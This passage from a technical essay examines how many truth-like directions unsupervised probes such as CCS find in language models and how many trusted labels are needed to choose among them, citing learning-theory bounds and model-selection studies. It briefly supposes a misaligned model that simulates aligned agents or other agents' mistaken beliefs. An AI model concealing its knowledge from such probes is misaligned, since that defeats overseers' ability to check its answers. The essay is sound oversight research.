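With a threshold of 90%, the groups are A, B and C; D and E; and F alone. Choosing among these three candidates requires at most two deciding bits. With a threshold of 85%, F joins the first group, leaving two candidates, so one bit is enough. If the six directions are orthogonal, counting subsets as Roger did would give six bits.

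The threshold should depend on how noisy the probes are. Two probes that track the same feature, but each make independent errors on 5% of questions, agree only 90.5% of the time. Repeating the same search on different samples of questions and comparing the results gives an estimate of this noise. The questions on which F and A disagree can help show whether F is a noisy copy of A. Noise should mostly affect questions where one probe's output is close to its cutoff between true and false, whereas a different feature is more likely to produce disagreements on questions of a particular kind, with both outputs far from the cutoff.

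The mix of questions also affects how often probes agree. If two unrelated probes each answer "no" 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the questions by chance. If the questions are easy, all six probes may agree on almost all of them, and the procedure will then put them in a single group. Probes are functionally equivalent only relative to a set of questions, so merging A, B and C is safe only for questions like the ones in the test.

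There is also a quick check that uses the probes' weights. Plain cosine similarity, which treats every direction in activation space alike, is zero for any two of Mennen's probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the comparison by how much the activations vary:

ρ(A, B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test questions. The result is the correlation between the two probes' raw scores on those questions. For Mennen's probes it is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

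Ying and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on one type of statement and tested them on another. The weighted similarity between the two types' probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity. Their explanation is that the activations effectively vary in fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so most of what plain cosine similarity compares has no effect on the answers. The weighted version needs no labels, so it can be used on hard questions. But even two probes with a correlation of 0.95 give opposite answers about 10% of the time if their scores are roughly normally distributed.

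### Arguments for a very long list

Counting by agreement shortens a list only if most of its members are near-duplicates. Roger argued that a model could contain a huge number of truth-like features that give different answers. Suppose that a model stores three unrelated facts in three separate positions of its activations. A statement of the first fact puts a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and its negation changes the 1 to −1. The other two facts work the same way. Any direction whose three entries are each 1 or −1 then gives every statement a score of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score.

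| Direction | "Cats are mammals" | "Iron is a metal" | "Mars is a planet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | True | True | True |
| (1, 1, −1) | True | True | False |
| (1, −1, 1) | True | False | True |
| (−1, 1, 1) | False | True | True |

Reversing these four directions brings the total to eight. If we multiply the scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities, the two statements in each pair get 0.993 and 0.007. These add up to one, and the CCS loss is about 0.00004 for all eight directions, so we can't use it to tell the correct labeling from the other seven.

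With d facts in d positions there are 2ᵈ such directions, or 2¹⁰²⁴ for activations the size of UnifiedQA's. Choosing among them would take one label per fact, so the search would not reduce the number of labels needed.

Roger thought it more likely that models instead store groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and combine these existing groups if a truth feature later becomes useful. Ten independent groups would give 1,024 combinations, the most Burns thought manageable, while a hundred would give 2¹⁰⁰. Roger guessed that the exponent runs into the hundreds.

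Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that for any yes-or-no labeling of a set of questions, however arbitrary, there is a probe with zero CCS loss. Let h be 1 where the answer is "yes" and 0 where it is "no". The probe outputs h on the "Yes" half of each contrast pair and 1 − h on the "No" half. The two outputs add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. N questions therefore have 2ᴺ labelings with a perfect score. They also prove that, under a symmetric version of the loss, an imperfect probe's answers can be changed to any others without changing the loss, by replacing each output p with 1 − p on both halves of the pairs where the answer should change.

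Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express these labelings, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. How much the restriction to linear probes narrows the choice depends on the number of questions. If there are no more questions than dimensions, and the differences between the halves of the pairs are linearly independent, then each possible labeling has a linear probe that produces it. With more questions, only some labelings remain possible, but there can still be an enormous number of them. If activations filled just 100 dimensions, a plane could divide 4,800 statements in about 2⁷⁰⁰ ways, which is a tiny fraction of 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ but still far too many to choose among with a few bits.

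Farquhar and colleagues also found that linear probes can learn some arbitrary labelings. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt asking whether a film review was positive. Many of their CCS probes then sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word but were only about 50% accurate at classifying sentiment. To sort by the word, a probe must output "yes" for the positive half of a "Banana" pair and the negative half of a "Shed" pair. The model's activations must therefore contain a direction for that combination of word and answer. If models form such combinations widely, any noticeable property of a question, such as its first word, can produce a truth-like feature.

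But labels on easy questions eliminate most of these candidates. A "Banana" detector gets about half of easy questions wrong, and so does a typical arbitrary labeling. Information for choosing between candidates is scarce only when they get the easy questions right and differ on the hard ones, so those are the candidates to count.

### Many simulated agents

The Google DeepMind researchers who proved the two theorems also made an argument that does apply to candidates of this kind. A highly capable model will need to predict other agents, including other highly capable AI systems, and may represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own. A misaligned model would probably model an aligned one well. It might also represent an agent exactly like itself except for being wrong about the point in question, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. Such an agent's beliefs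 would be logically consistent. Unlike human beliefs, they wouldn't stay near 50% on questions beyond human knowledge, so Burns's test for the human-belief feature would not identify them.

These authors expected far more than a handful of agents, some of which might appear only with a particular prompt. They gave a probability above 95% that CCS will not directly help carry out alignment strategies, and 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general will not. Both probabilities concern usefulness, not the number of candidates. The authors admitted that they had no solid evidence against there being only a few candidates. In one experiment, they looked for the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance and found only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of them still gave 90 to 95% to the hypothesis that CCS can find other agents' beliefs, and one gave it 75%.

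Burns would answer that a model able to simulate an agent does not do so on every question. This seems right for most agents, but it is less reassuring for those the model has reason to keep in mind, such as its user or its evaluators. The authors themselves thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of the agents it simulates. They spent some time trying to turn that difference into a search criterion but did not succeed.

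### What could keep the number down

One reply to Roger is that a network cannot compute more useful features than it has parameters, and the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the activations' dimension, not exponentially. GPT-J has about 6 billion parameters, so choosing one feature would take at most 33 bits of information instead of thousands. Roger answered that CCS looks for any direction with a low loss, whether or not the model computes it as a separate feature. His eight directions all exist even if the model stores only three facts. The parameter bound would help only if the search could exclude directions that the model does not use.

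The activations themselves don't impose a small limit either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features that a linear probe can read, provided no more than k are active at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a nearly matching lower bound means that k can't grow much faster than the square root of the dimension. This is somewhat encouraging for Burns, whose first hypothesis concerned only the features that a model represents consistently, because features active on almost every question all count towards k.

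A linear probe can express a great many labelings, so the main reason to expect a short list of candidates in practice is that the search favors prominent features. It favors them whether or not they track truth, so the list may leave out the truth feature.

Stricter consistency rules can eliminate candidate directions without narrowing down the labels of the original facts. Suppose we add the three statements that join two of the facts above with "and", each with its own position in the activations. There are now six positions, and 64 directions obey the negation rule. Only eight of these also make each "and" statement true exactly when both its parts are true. These eight correspond to the eight possible labelings of the original three facts, because any labeling of unrelated facts extends consistently to compounds of them.

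Logical connections between the facts rule out more labelings. If the first fact implies the second, six of the eight labelings remain, and if the second also implies the third, only four do. Real facts have many such connections, so a probe that mislabels one fact may have to mislabel many others to stay consistent. This should eliminate many of Roger's combinations, but it doesn't rule out the beliefs of a simulated agent if those beliefs are coherent.

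### What recent measurements show

Several recent experiments measure how many directions carry information about truth. Most use labels, so they show what a model's activations contain rather than what an unsupervised search would return.

Some of these directions seem redundant. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of up to five orthogonal directions that, along with their mixtures, all influence a model's yes-or-no answers to factual statements. They found full sets of five in the larger Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, while the smaller models' results deteriorated beyond one or two directions. They selected the directions for having the same effect on the same simple facts, so a full set of five could still be a single functional candidate.

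Other directions give different answers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, computed a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B from affirmative sentences. It ranked true sentences above false ones 98% of the time for affirmative sentences, but only 8% of the time for negated ones. A direction computed from both kinds of sentence ranked negated sentences correctly about 95% of the time. These two directions are different candidates, though a few easy negated sentences would be enough to choose between them.

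Even this pair is not present at every layer of a model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B each direction explains. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated. An earlier finding that truth occupies two dimensions came from layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that it reflects a transition between the two directions. The number of candidates is therefore likely to vary by layer.

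The number also grows with the variety of the questions. On 45 pairs of common facts, Vicidomini found that a single direction did nearly as well as a full supervised probe, with a ranking score of 0.94 against the probe's 0.99. On a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions, the direction scored 0.64 and the probe 0.84, so one direction was evidently not enough for the mixture.

The most detailed evidence comes from Ying and colleagues, who extracted five orthogonal directions that work for all their types of statement, others that work for some types, and four for each type that work only for that type. The five general directions are probably close to one functional candidate, since all of them are accurate on nearly all statements. The specialized ones are closer to Roger's groups of facts. If five types of statement each have their own direction, a probe could combine those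 directions with any of 32 sets of signs, which would determine the types it labels correctly and the types it labels in reverse. Here too, one or two easy labels per type would remove the wrong combinations, provided every type includes questions people can answer.

Two of their datasets come closer to the choice Burns had in mind. In one, the model either kept its original answer or switched to the one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55 on both, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on the second dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to swap true and false. Truth and what the user expects therefore seem to be at least partly separate features in current models. The separation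 also depends on training. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected the switched answers better in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62).

All these counts assume that the model represents every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements that included invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found a separate signal for statements that the model has no grounds to call true or false, and found that truth and falsehood are not symmetric. A probe with only two possible answers must still label statements of this third kind true or false, so two probes that agree on everything the model knows may disagree on them. The agreement table would then show two candidates where there is only one. Questions on which the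 model appears to have no information are therefore worth removing before counting, though they may be difficult to identify among hard questions.

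## How many trusted labels a choice requires

Suppose counting by agreement leaves eight candidates that all answer easy questions correctly but differ on some harder ones. Choosing one of the eight takes three bits of information. A researcher who picks the questions well may get those bits from three trusted labels, while one who picks at random may need about fifty.

A label helps only if the surviving candidates disagree on the question. If all eight candidates answer "yes", a trusted "yes" eliminates none of them. If four answer "yes" and four "no", either label eliminates four and so provides one bit. If seven answer "yes" and one "no", a "no" label settles the choice, but a "yes" label eliminates only one candidate. When every candidate is equally likely to be right, this seven-to-one split provides 0.54 bits on average. No yes-or-no question can provide more than one bit on average,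 so k labels can't guarantee a choice among more than 2ᵏ candidates.

### Labels on random questions

The simplest procedure is to draw questions at random from those the probe will answer, get a trusted label for each, and discard every candidate that gets one wrong. We assume for now that one candidate is the truth feature and that it agrees with every label.

A wrong candidate that differs from the truth feature on a fraction d of the questions passes one random label with probability 1 − d, and m labels with probability (1 − d)ᵐ. If there are N candidates, N − 1 of them are wrong. The chance that at least one wrong candidate survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, or (N − 1)(1 − d)ᵐ, even if their mistakes overlap. To keep this below an acceptable failure rate δ, we need

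m ≥ ln((N − 1)/δ) / (−ln(1 − d))

With eight candidates, d = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5%, the numerator is ln 140, or 4.94, and the denominator is 0.105, so 47 labels are enough. With 2²⁰ candidates, just over a million, 161 labels are enough, because each doubling of the list adds fewer than seven.

The learning theory textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a slightly simpler version of this bound for any finite list of rules. It is ln(N/δ)/d, or 51 labels for the first case.

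The choice requires 47 labels, though it involves only three bits of information, because any given wrong candidate differs from the truth feature on only about five of the 47 questions. The other labels can't help distinguish the two.

In practice nobody knows d in advance, but the bound still supports a weaker claim. After 47 correct labels, we can be 95% confident that every surviving candidate differs from the truth feature on less than a tenth of questions like those sampled. If all the labels come from easy questions, the surviving candidates may still disagree on every hard one.

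### Choosing each question after the last answer

A researcher can run the candidates on new questions without labels, find where they disagree, and then label only the questions that help choose between them. With eight candidates, the first question should divide them four against four. Its label rules out four, a second question divides the remaining four two against two, and a third decides between the last two. The second question can depend on the first answer, so the same three questions don't have to separate all eight candidates.

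Some steps may have no question that splits the remaining candidates evenly. The table compares random questions with two adaptive cases. The last column assumes that the best available question always puts at least a quarter of the remaining candidates on the smaller side, and that every label agrees with the larger side.

| Candidates | Random questions (d = 0.1, 5% failure) | Even splits | Quarter splits, worst case |
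|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 95 | 10 | 21 |
| 1,048,576 | 161 | 20 | 45 |

Uneven splits therefore add few labels as long as the smaller side is a fair share of the remaining candidates. Many more labels can be needed when each wrong candidate errs on only a few questions, different from those the others get wrong. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a list of rules as the number of labeled examples that a teacher who knows the right rule must show to exclude all the others, in the worst case. The paper describes a list in which one rule gives "yes" for every question and each of the others gives "no" for exactly one, a different question for each rule. If the first rule is right, every label excludes only one rival. Eight candidates then require seven labels, and a million require nearly a million, even when a teacher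 chooses the questions. Removing the first rule reduces the teaching dimension to one, because a single "no" identifies any of the rest.

This list resembles a case that Farquhar and colleagues raised, in which a model represents agents exactly like itself except that each is wrong about one point. If the candidates are the truth feature and a thousand such agents, identifying the truth feature takes far more than log₂ N labels. Choosing one of these agents by mistake would usually do little harm, though, unless it is wrong about the question that matters.

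The textbook also covers the case where the researcher can't choose the questions but learns each correct answer after the candidates have answered. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the surviving candidates and then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the survivors, so for N candidates the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, whatever order the questions come in. The limit is three mistakes for eight candidates and about 20 for a million. Following an arbitrary survivor instead could lead to up to N − 1 mistakes. The halving algorithm is useful when a few mistakes are tolerable, but much less so when the first mistake could be approving a program with a hidden flaw.

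### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Both procedures discard a candidate after one wrong answer, so a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the truth feature. A correct label can also eliminate it if the model has the answer wrong.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analyze the remedy of keeping every candidate and choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. They assume that each label is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, and that e is below one half, since at one half the labels would carry no information.

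To compare two candidates, we can ignore the questions on which they agree, since those labels affect both scores equally. On each of the m questions where they differ, the label supports one candidate or the other. The wrong candidate can win or tie only if at least half of these labels are wrong, when the expected share is e. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, bounds the chance of this by

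exp(−2m(½ − e)²) = exp(−m(1 − 2e)²/2)

With eight candidates, the truth feature has to outperform the seven others. Keeping the total failure rate below 5% when the error rate e is 0.2 requires 28 labels (4.94/0.18, rounded up) per comparison, all on questions where the two candidates differ. The next table gives this number for other error rates.

| Wrong labels | Disagreement labels per pair, 8 candidates | Disagreement labels per pair, 2²⁰ candidates |
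|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 53 |
| 20% | 28 | 94 |
| 30% | 62 | 211 |
| 40% | 248 | 843 |

The bound overestimates the number of labels needed. For eight candidates and 20% wrong labels, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 13 labels per pair instead of 28. The same label can also help compare several pairs. If suitable questions exist, seven can be chosen so that every two of the eight candidates disagree on exactly four. Seven such sets, 49 labels in all, then provide 28 useful labels for every pair. With random questions and d = 0.1, reaching the same failure rate takes about 300 labels.

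Increasing the share of wrong labels from 10% to 40% multiplies the number of trusted labels required by about sixteen, while increasing the number of candidates from eight to a million multiplies it by less than four. When labels are scarce, making each one more reliable therefore often helps more than reducing the number of candidates.

### Near-duplicates

If a wrong candidate differs from the truth feature on only one question in a thousand, the number of error-free random labels needed rises from 47 to about 4,900. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since someone who wants answers that are right 90% of the time can use either candidate. But the two probes in the hidden-flaw case might agree on 999 programs out of 1,000 and differ on the one with the flaw. There is a 95% chance that 47 random labels would all fall on programs where the probes agree.

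One correct label on the remaining program would be enough to choose between these two probes. When d is tiny, a researcher who picks questions at random needs many labels, but d doesn't affect the number needed on questions already known to separate the candidates.

### Errors that favor one candidate

The calculation for wrong labels assumes that the errors are unrelated to the candidates. Suppose people label 1,000 questions, and the truth feature and the human-belief feature differ on 50 of them. The labelers get the other 950 right but follow the common belief on 40 of the 50. Their labels are 96% correct, but they differ from the truth feature on 40 questions and from the human-belief feature on only 10, so the human-belief feature is chosen.

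For this pair, the formula should use the labelers' 80% error rate on the questions where the two features differ, not their 4% overall rate. When the error rate is above one half, more labels make the wrong choice more likely. With 28 labels drawn from those 50 questions, the truth feature would be chosen less than 1% of the time. Even if the labelers had been wrong on 26 of the 50, an overall error rate of 2.6%, the full set of labels would have favored the human-belief feature.

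Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the extreme version of this problem, in which each example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary who knows the right rule and the learner's current state, and can choose both the question and the label. They used this worst case because errors in practice, such as a faulty teacher's or a bad transmission line's, seldom take a convenient form.

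If two candidates differ on a fraction d of the questions, such an adversary can make the choice impossible by controlling a share d/(1 + d) of the labels. For d = 0.1, this is one label in eleven. The other ten are honest, and on average one of them falls on a question where the candidates differ. The adversary cancels it by picking a similar question and giving the opposite label, so the candidates stay tied on average however many labels are collected. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* confirms that this limit does not depend on sample size. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) points out that if the errors are random instead, learners can reach any accuracy at any error rate below one half.

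This applies even without malice if all the labelers share a misconception. Hiring more people who share it won't help. The only remedy is to find labels whose errors have a different cause.

### When the truth feature is not on the list

So far the truth feature has always been among the candidates. If the search missed it, reliable labels should eventually eliminate every candidate, revealing that the truth feature is missing. A few labels may not be enough. Suppose 1,024 candidates answer hard questions no better than coin flips. After ten labels, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them still has a perfect score.

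If the labels contain errors, choosing the candidate with the fewest disagreements doesn't reveal the problem, because some candidate always has the lowest count. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide the winner's error rate into approximation error, which is the error rate of the best candidate on the list, and estimation error, which is the additional error from having too few labels to find that candidate. More labels reduce only the estimation error. If the approximation error is large, the researcher has to search again with other prompts, layers or kinds of probe.

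Testing the winner on fresh trusted labels shows whether it is accurate enough to use. The labels used for the choice tend to overstate its accuracy, since it may have won partly by luck. If it gets 29 fresh random questions right without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10%. With 59 correct answers and no mistakes, we can be equally confident that the rate is below 5%. If it makes some mistakes, 100 labels are enough to estimate its error rate to within 14 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about four, with the same confidence. The best direction that Schouten and Bloem reported on COPA was right 70% of the time, so it would get about 30 of 100 fresh questions wrong, and a user could reject it even though it had beaten the other candidates.

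If a fraction e of the fresh labels are wrong at random, the test needs a correction. Angluin and Laird show that a candidate with error rate d disagrees with a share e + d(1 − 2e) of the labels. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect candidate disagrees with 20% of them, and one with a 10% error rate disagrees with 26%. If the winner disagrees with 35%, its error rate is about 25%. The correction requires a separate estimate of e, because either a poor winner or poor labels could cause the same disagreement.

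The test does not detect biased labels. If the labelers share a misconception, the human-belief feature will match their fresh labels as well as it matched the old ones.

### Very long lists

These formulas also apply to Roger's 2¹⁰²⁴ labelings of 1,024 unrelated facts. A label on any fact eliminates exactly half of the remaining labelings, so each label provides one full bit of information.

Each label settles only the fact it is about. At every stage, the remaining candidates are evenly split on every unlabeled fact. After 1,023 labels, two candidates remain, and they disagree on the last fact. If that fact is beyond human knowledge, people cannot infer it from the other labels.

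Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same construction to prove the No-Free-Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method succeeds on every task. They take 2m questions, allow every possible labeling, and give the learner m labeled examples. At least half of the questions remain unlabeled, and the learner can only guess their answers because the labels it has seen give no information about them. Its error rate, averaged over all the labelings, is therefore at least one quarter, whatever method it uses.

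A large number of candidates does not by itself make the choice hopeless. If the model instead stores a hundred independent groups of facts, choosing among the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations takes 100 labels, one from each group, but each label also settles every other fact in its group. If each group contains a thousand facts, 100 labels settle 100,000. Linear probes fall between these two cases. By the earlier estimate, they can divide 4,800 statements in about 2⁷⁰⁰ ways, so if each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, about 700 labels would settle the other roughly 4,100 statements.

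The number of labels needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a long list does not by itself rule out finding the right one. Roger allowed that thousands of bits could still be enough to pick out the right feature from an exponentially long list. Collecting that many labels would be expensive but possible if people could answer at least one question in each group. If people cannot answer any question in one group, labels on the other 99 groups still leave two candidates, and people cannot provide the label that would decide between them.

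## What small labeled sets have achieved in choosing among models

Before anyone searched language models for truth, machine-learning researchers were training many models without suitable labels and then trying to pick a good one. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns images. Its candidates are noisy and none is exactly right, so it is a more realistic test than the calculations above. However, researchers usually took the few labels from the task they wanted the model to perform, and someone choosing a truth probe for very hard questions may have no such labels.

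### Disentangled representations

In a disentangled representation of images, each number tracks one factor, such as an object's position or size, and ignores the others. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can find such a representation from images alone without further assumptions. Suppose position a and size b are independent and follow the same bell curve centered at zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve, so a model that stores these mixtures can explain the images just as well as one that stores position and size. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem describes a similar problem for CCS, whose loss cannot distinguish the correct labeling from the others.

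Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models with six methods. Some models separated the factors well, but nothing measurable without labels reliably identified those models. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in quality on average, and method and settings together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. When they chose settings on one labeled dataset and used them on another, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same and only the random start changed. This is discouraging for plans to tune a search for truth on easy questions and then use the same settings on hard ones.

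A few labels from the right dataset worked much better. In the follow-up, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained 23,040 models without labels, in groups of 36, and chose the best in each group using either 100 or 1,000 labeled images. Two of their three quality measures ranked the models in much the same order on 100 images as on 10,000 test images. Rounding the labels to five values, or giving each one a 10% chance of being random, made little difference.

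But these labels contained more information than a yes-or-no answer. Each gave the value of every factor in the image, and in one dataset the type of car alone had 183 possible values, so it could provide up to 7.5 bits. Choosing one model out of 36 takes 5.2 bits. A hundred yes-or-no answers about hard questions would provide much less information than a hundred labeled images.

Locatello and colleagues also compared training on some of the labels with saving them all for choosing among models. With 100 labels, training on 90 and choosing with 10 did better in 70.5% of trials. Training on only the labeled images did worse than either approach. These results support Christiano's advice to add whatever labels one has to the training. Doing so is riskier if the labels share a bias, because training on them pulls every candidate towards that bias, whereas candidates produced without them may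 still include an unbiased one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical rule for combining a few labels with an unsupervised preference. It scores a complete labeling by its accuracy on the N available labels, minus a penalty for being improbable according to a pretrained model. The penalty is

√((−2 log₂ P + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the labeling and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Consider two labelings with probabilities of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, and let δ be 5%. With 100 labels, the less probable one must be 12 percentage points more accurate to win. With 1,000 labels, a lead of four points is enough. The guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates correct answers. On questions where most people are wrong, a model trained on their writing may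 instead assign a higher probability to the human-belief labeling, and the rule would then need more labels to overcome that preference.

### Choosing a model for a new domain

Going from easy questions to hard ones resembles a change of domain, as when a classifier trained on drawings has to label photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests in which a classifier trains on several domains and then faces one it has not seen. For each algorithm, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 20 versions with different settings and compared three rules for choosing among them.

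With ordinary training, choosing settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains gave an average accuracy of 67.0%. Leaving out each training domain in turn and choosing the settings that did best on the omitted domain gave 63.8%. Choosing with labels from the test domain gave 68.9%.

The average gain of two points includes a much larger gain on colored handwritten digits, where color is a misleading cue. One algorithm tested, invariant risk minimization, is designed to use only features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. Its accuracy was 51.8%, close to guessing, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using labels from the training domains, and 70.2% when they used labels from the test domain. Better versions were among the candidates, but the training-domain labels did not identify them. A search for the truth feature could fail in the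 same way if a misleading feature predicts the easy labels as well as the truth feature does.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a related setting, the algorithm also sees unlabeled examples from the new domain, called the target. Researchers have proposed many scores, called validators, for choosing a model without target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) tested validators on a million saved models from ten algorithms. Accuracy on the original domain was the best validator for six of the ten algorithms.

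Some of the other validators failed badly. One gives higher scores to models with confident predictions, much as the confidence term in CCS does. On one task, it gave roughly the same score to models whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 70%. On another task, a validator based on how well the target examples cluster gave its highest scores to the least accurate models, so picking the top-scoring model would have been worse than choosing at random.

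*A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (Salvador, Fatras and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a small labeled target set helps in choosing a model for partial domain adaptation, where the target contains only some of the original categories. The table gives the target accuracy of the chosen models for three of the paper's adaptation methods, MPOT, BA3US and SAFN, on two image datasets.

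| Method and dataset | Four label-free rules, worst to best | One label per category | 100 random labels | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPOT, Office-Home | 46.9–66.2% | 68.3% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| BA3US, Office-Home | 62.3–75.4% | 65.6% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| SAFN, Office-Home | 61.4–62.6% | 49.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| MPOT, VisDA | 61.6–78.4% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 87.0% |

With 100 random labels, the chosen model was usually within about a point of the one chosen with every label, although MPOT on Office-Home lost four points. Fifty random labels did worse than 100, and one label per category (25 labels on Office-Home and six on VisDA) was sometimes worse than using no labels.

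Sampling error explains much of this. If a model is 75% accurate, its measured accuracy on 25 random labels has a standard error of about nine points, so the best-scoring of many versions may have been lucky. With 100 labels, the standard error is still about four points. Versions whose accuracies differ by only that much are hard to tell apart, but choosing the worse one loses little accuracy.

The best label-free rule sometimes did as well as 100 labels, but nobody could have known in advance which rule that would be. Only one of the 49 combinations of method and selection rule that Salvador and colleagues tried gave consistent results on both datasets. It used soft neighborhood density, which scores a model by how closely its target examples cluster. But Musgrave and colleagues found that this rule consistently did worse than all the others they tested. The best rule evidently depends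 on the data and the algorithm, and finding it requires labels.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

The candidates in those studies differed by accident, but in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train candidates to differ so that each label gives more information about which one to keep. In their example, every training image shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier could learn to recognize the animal and another the background, and both would label every training image correctly. A single labeled image of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them.

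The truth feature and the human-belief feature pose a similar problem, since both can fit every easy label. The method, called DivDis, works as follows:

1. Build a neural network with several output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. Each head is a candidate classifier.
2. Train every head to label the training images correctly.
3. At the same time, run the heads on unlabeled target images and penalize each pair for the mutual information between their predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
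4. If necessary, also penalize heads whose mix of answers differs from an expected mix, so that no head gives every target image the same label.
5. Sort the target images by how much the heads disagree, get labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

Step 3 uses mutual information instead of rewarding disagreement, because a head that reversed another's answers would always disagree with it while using the same feature. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" half the time. If they always agree or always disagree, one head's answer determines the other's, and the mutual information is one bit. If they agree half the time, it is zero.

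Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with two heads on pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the hardest version, the background matched the bird in every training image. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, ordinary training scored 7.0% accuracy, and the best of the other methods designed to resist misleading cues scored 47.1%, slightly below chance. DivDis reached 82.4% with 16 labels. With only four labels, it still outperformed two methods that used 128 target labels for training.

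A separate test used images showing a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle side by side. One label on an image where the heads disagreed was enough to choose the better head, while choosing it with labels on random images took about 32.

Lee and colleagues also trained two networks independently on the bird images and kept only the final step of their method, choosing between the networks. Accuracy was 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird. The result supports generating varied candidates before using any labels, since restarting the same search may find the same prominent feature each time.

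DivDis sometimes did worse than other methods. In one test, the task was to recognize wavy hair in photographs of faces, and the misleading cue was high cheekbones. DivDis scored 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for a method that gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. It also had trouble when more features predicted the label. In one experiment, each input combined four small images, and in training all four predicted the label perfectly. The next table shows how well the best of four heads tracked each feature, along with the upper bound that Lee and colleagues give. Guessing scores 50%.

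| Feature | Best DivDis head | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photographs of objects | 53.4% | 68.7% |

If the photographs were the intended feature, no number of labels would help much, because none of the heads had learned it well. Heads could also fail to learn truth well in a model that represents several other features more prominently.

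DivDis is also difficult to apply to truth probes because it trains heads to give nearly independent answers on the target data. In the tests with digits and vehicles, the two features were unrelated on that data, but truth and human belief probably agree on most hard questions as well as easy ones. If they agree on 90%, and each gives "yes" half the time, their mutual information is 0.53 bits. DivDis's penalty on mutual information would then push the heads away from this pair, perhaps towards one of the two features and something irrelevant. The unlabeled questions would need to include many on which truth and human belief differ.

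DivDis selects for labeling exactly the images on which its heads disagree. People can easily label an image of a cow in a desert, but they may be unable to answer the questions on which candidate truth probes disagree.

### The closest test on language models

Canavan and colleagues tried to reproduce that situation. They gave each method unlabeled hard questions, labeled easy questions about comparing numbers, and a pretrained language model, either the 8-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used the hard questions' labels mainly for scoring, but also to orient the unsupervised probes and to pick the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified math problems. The last two uses make the results somewhat optimistic.

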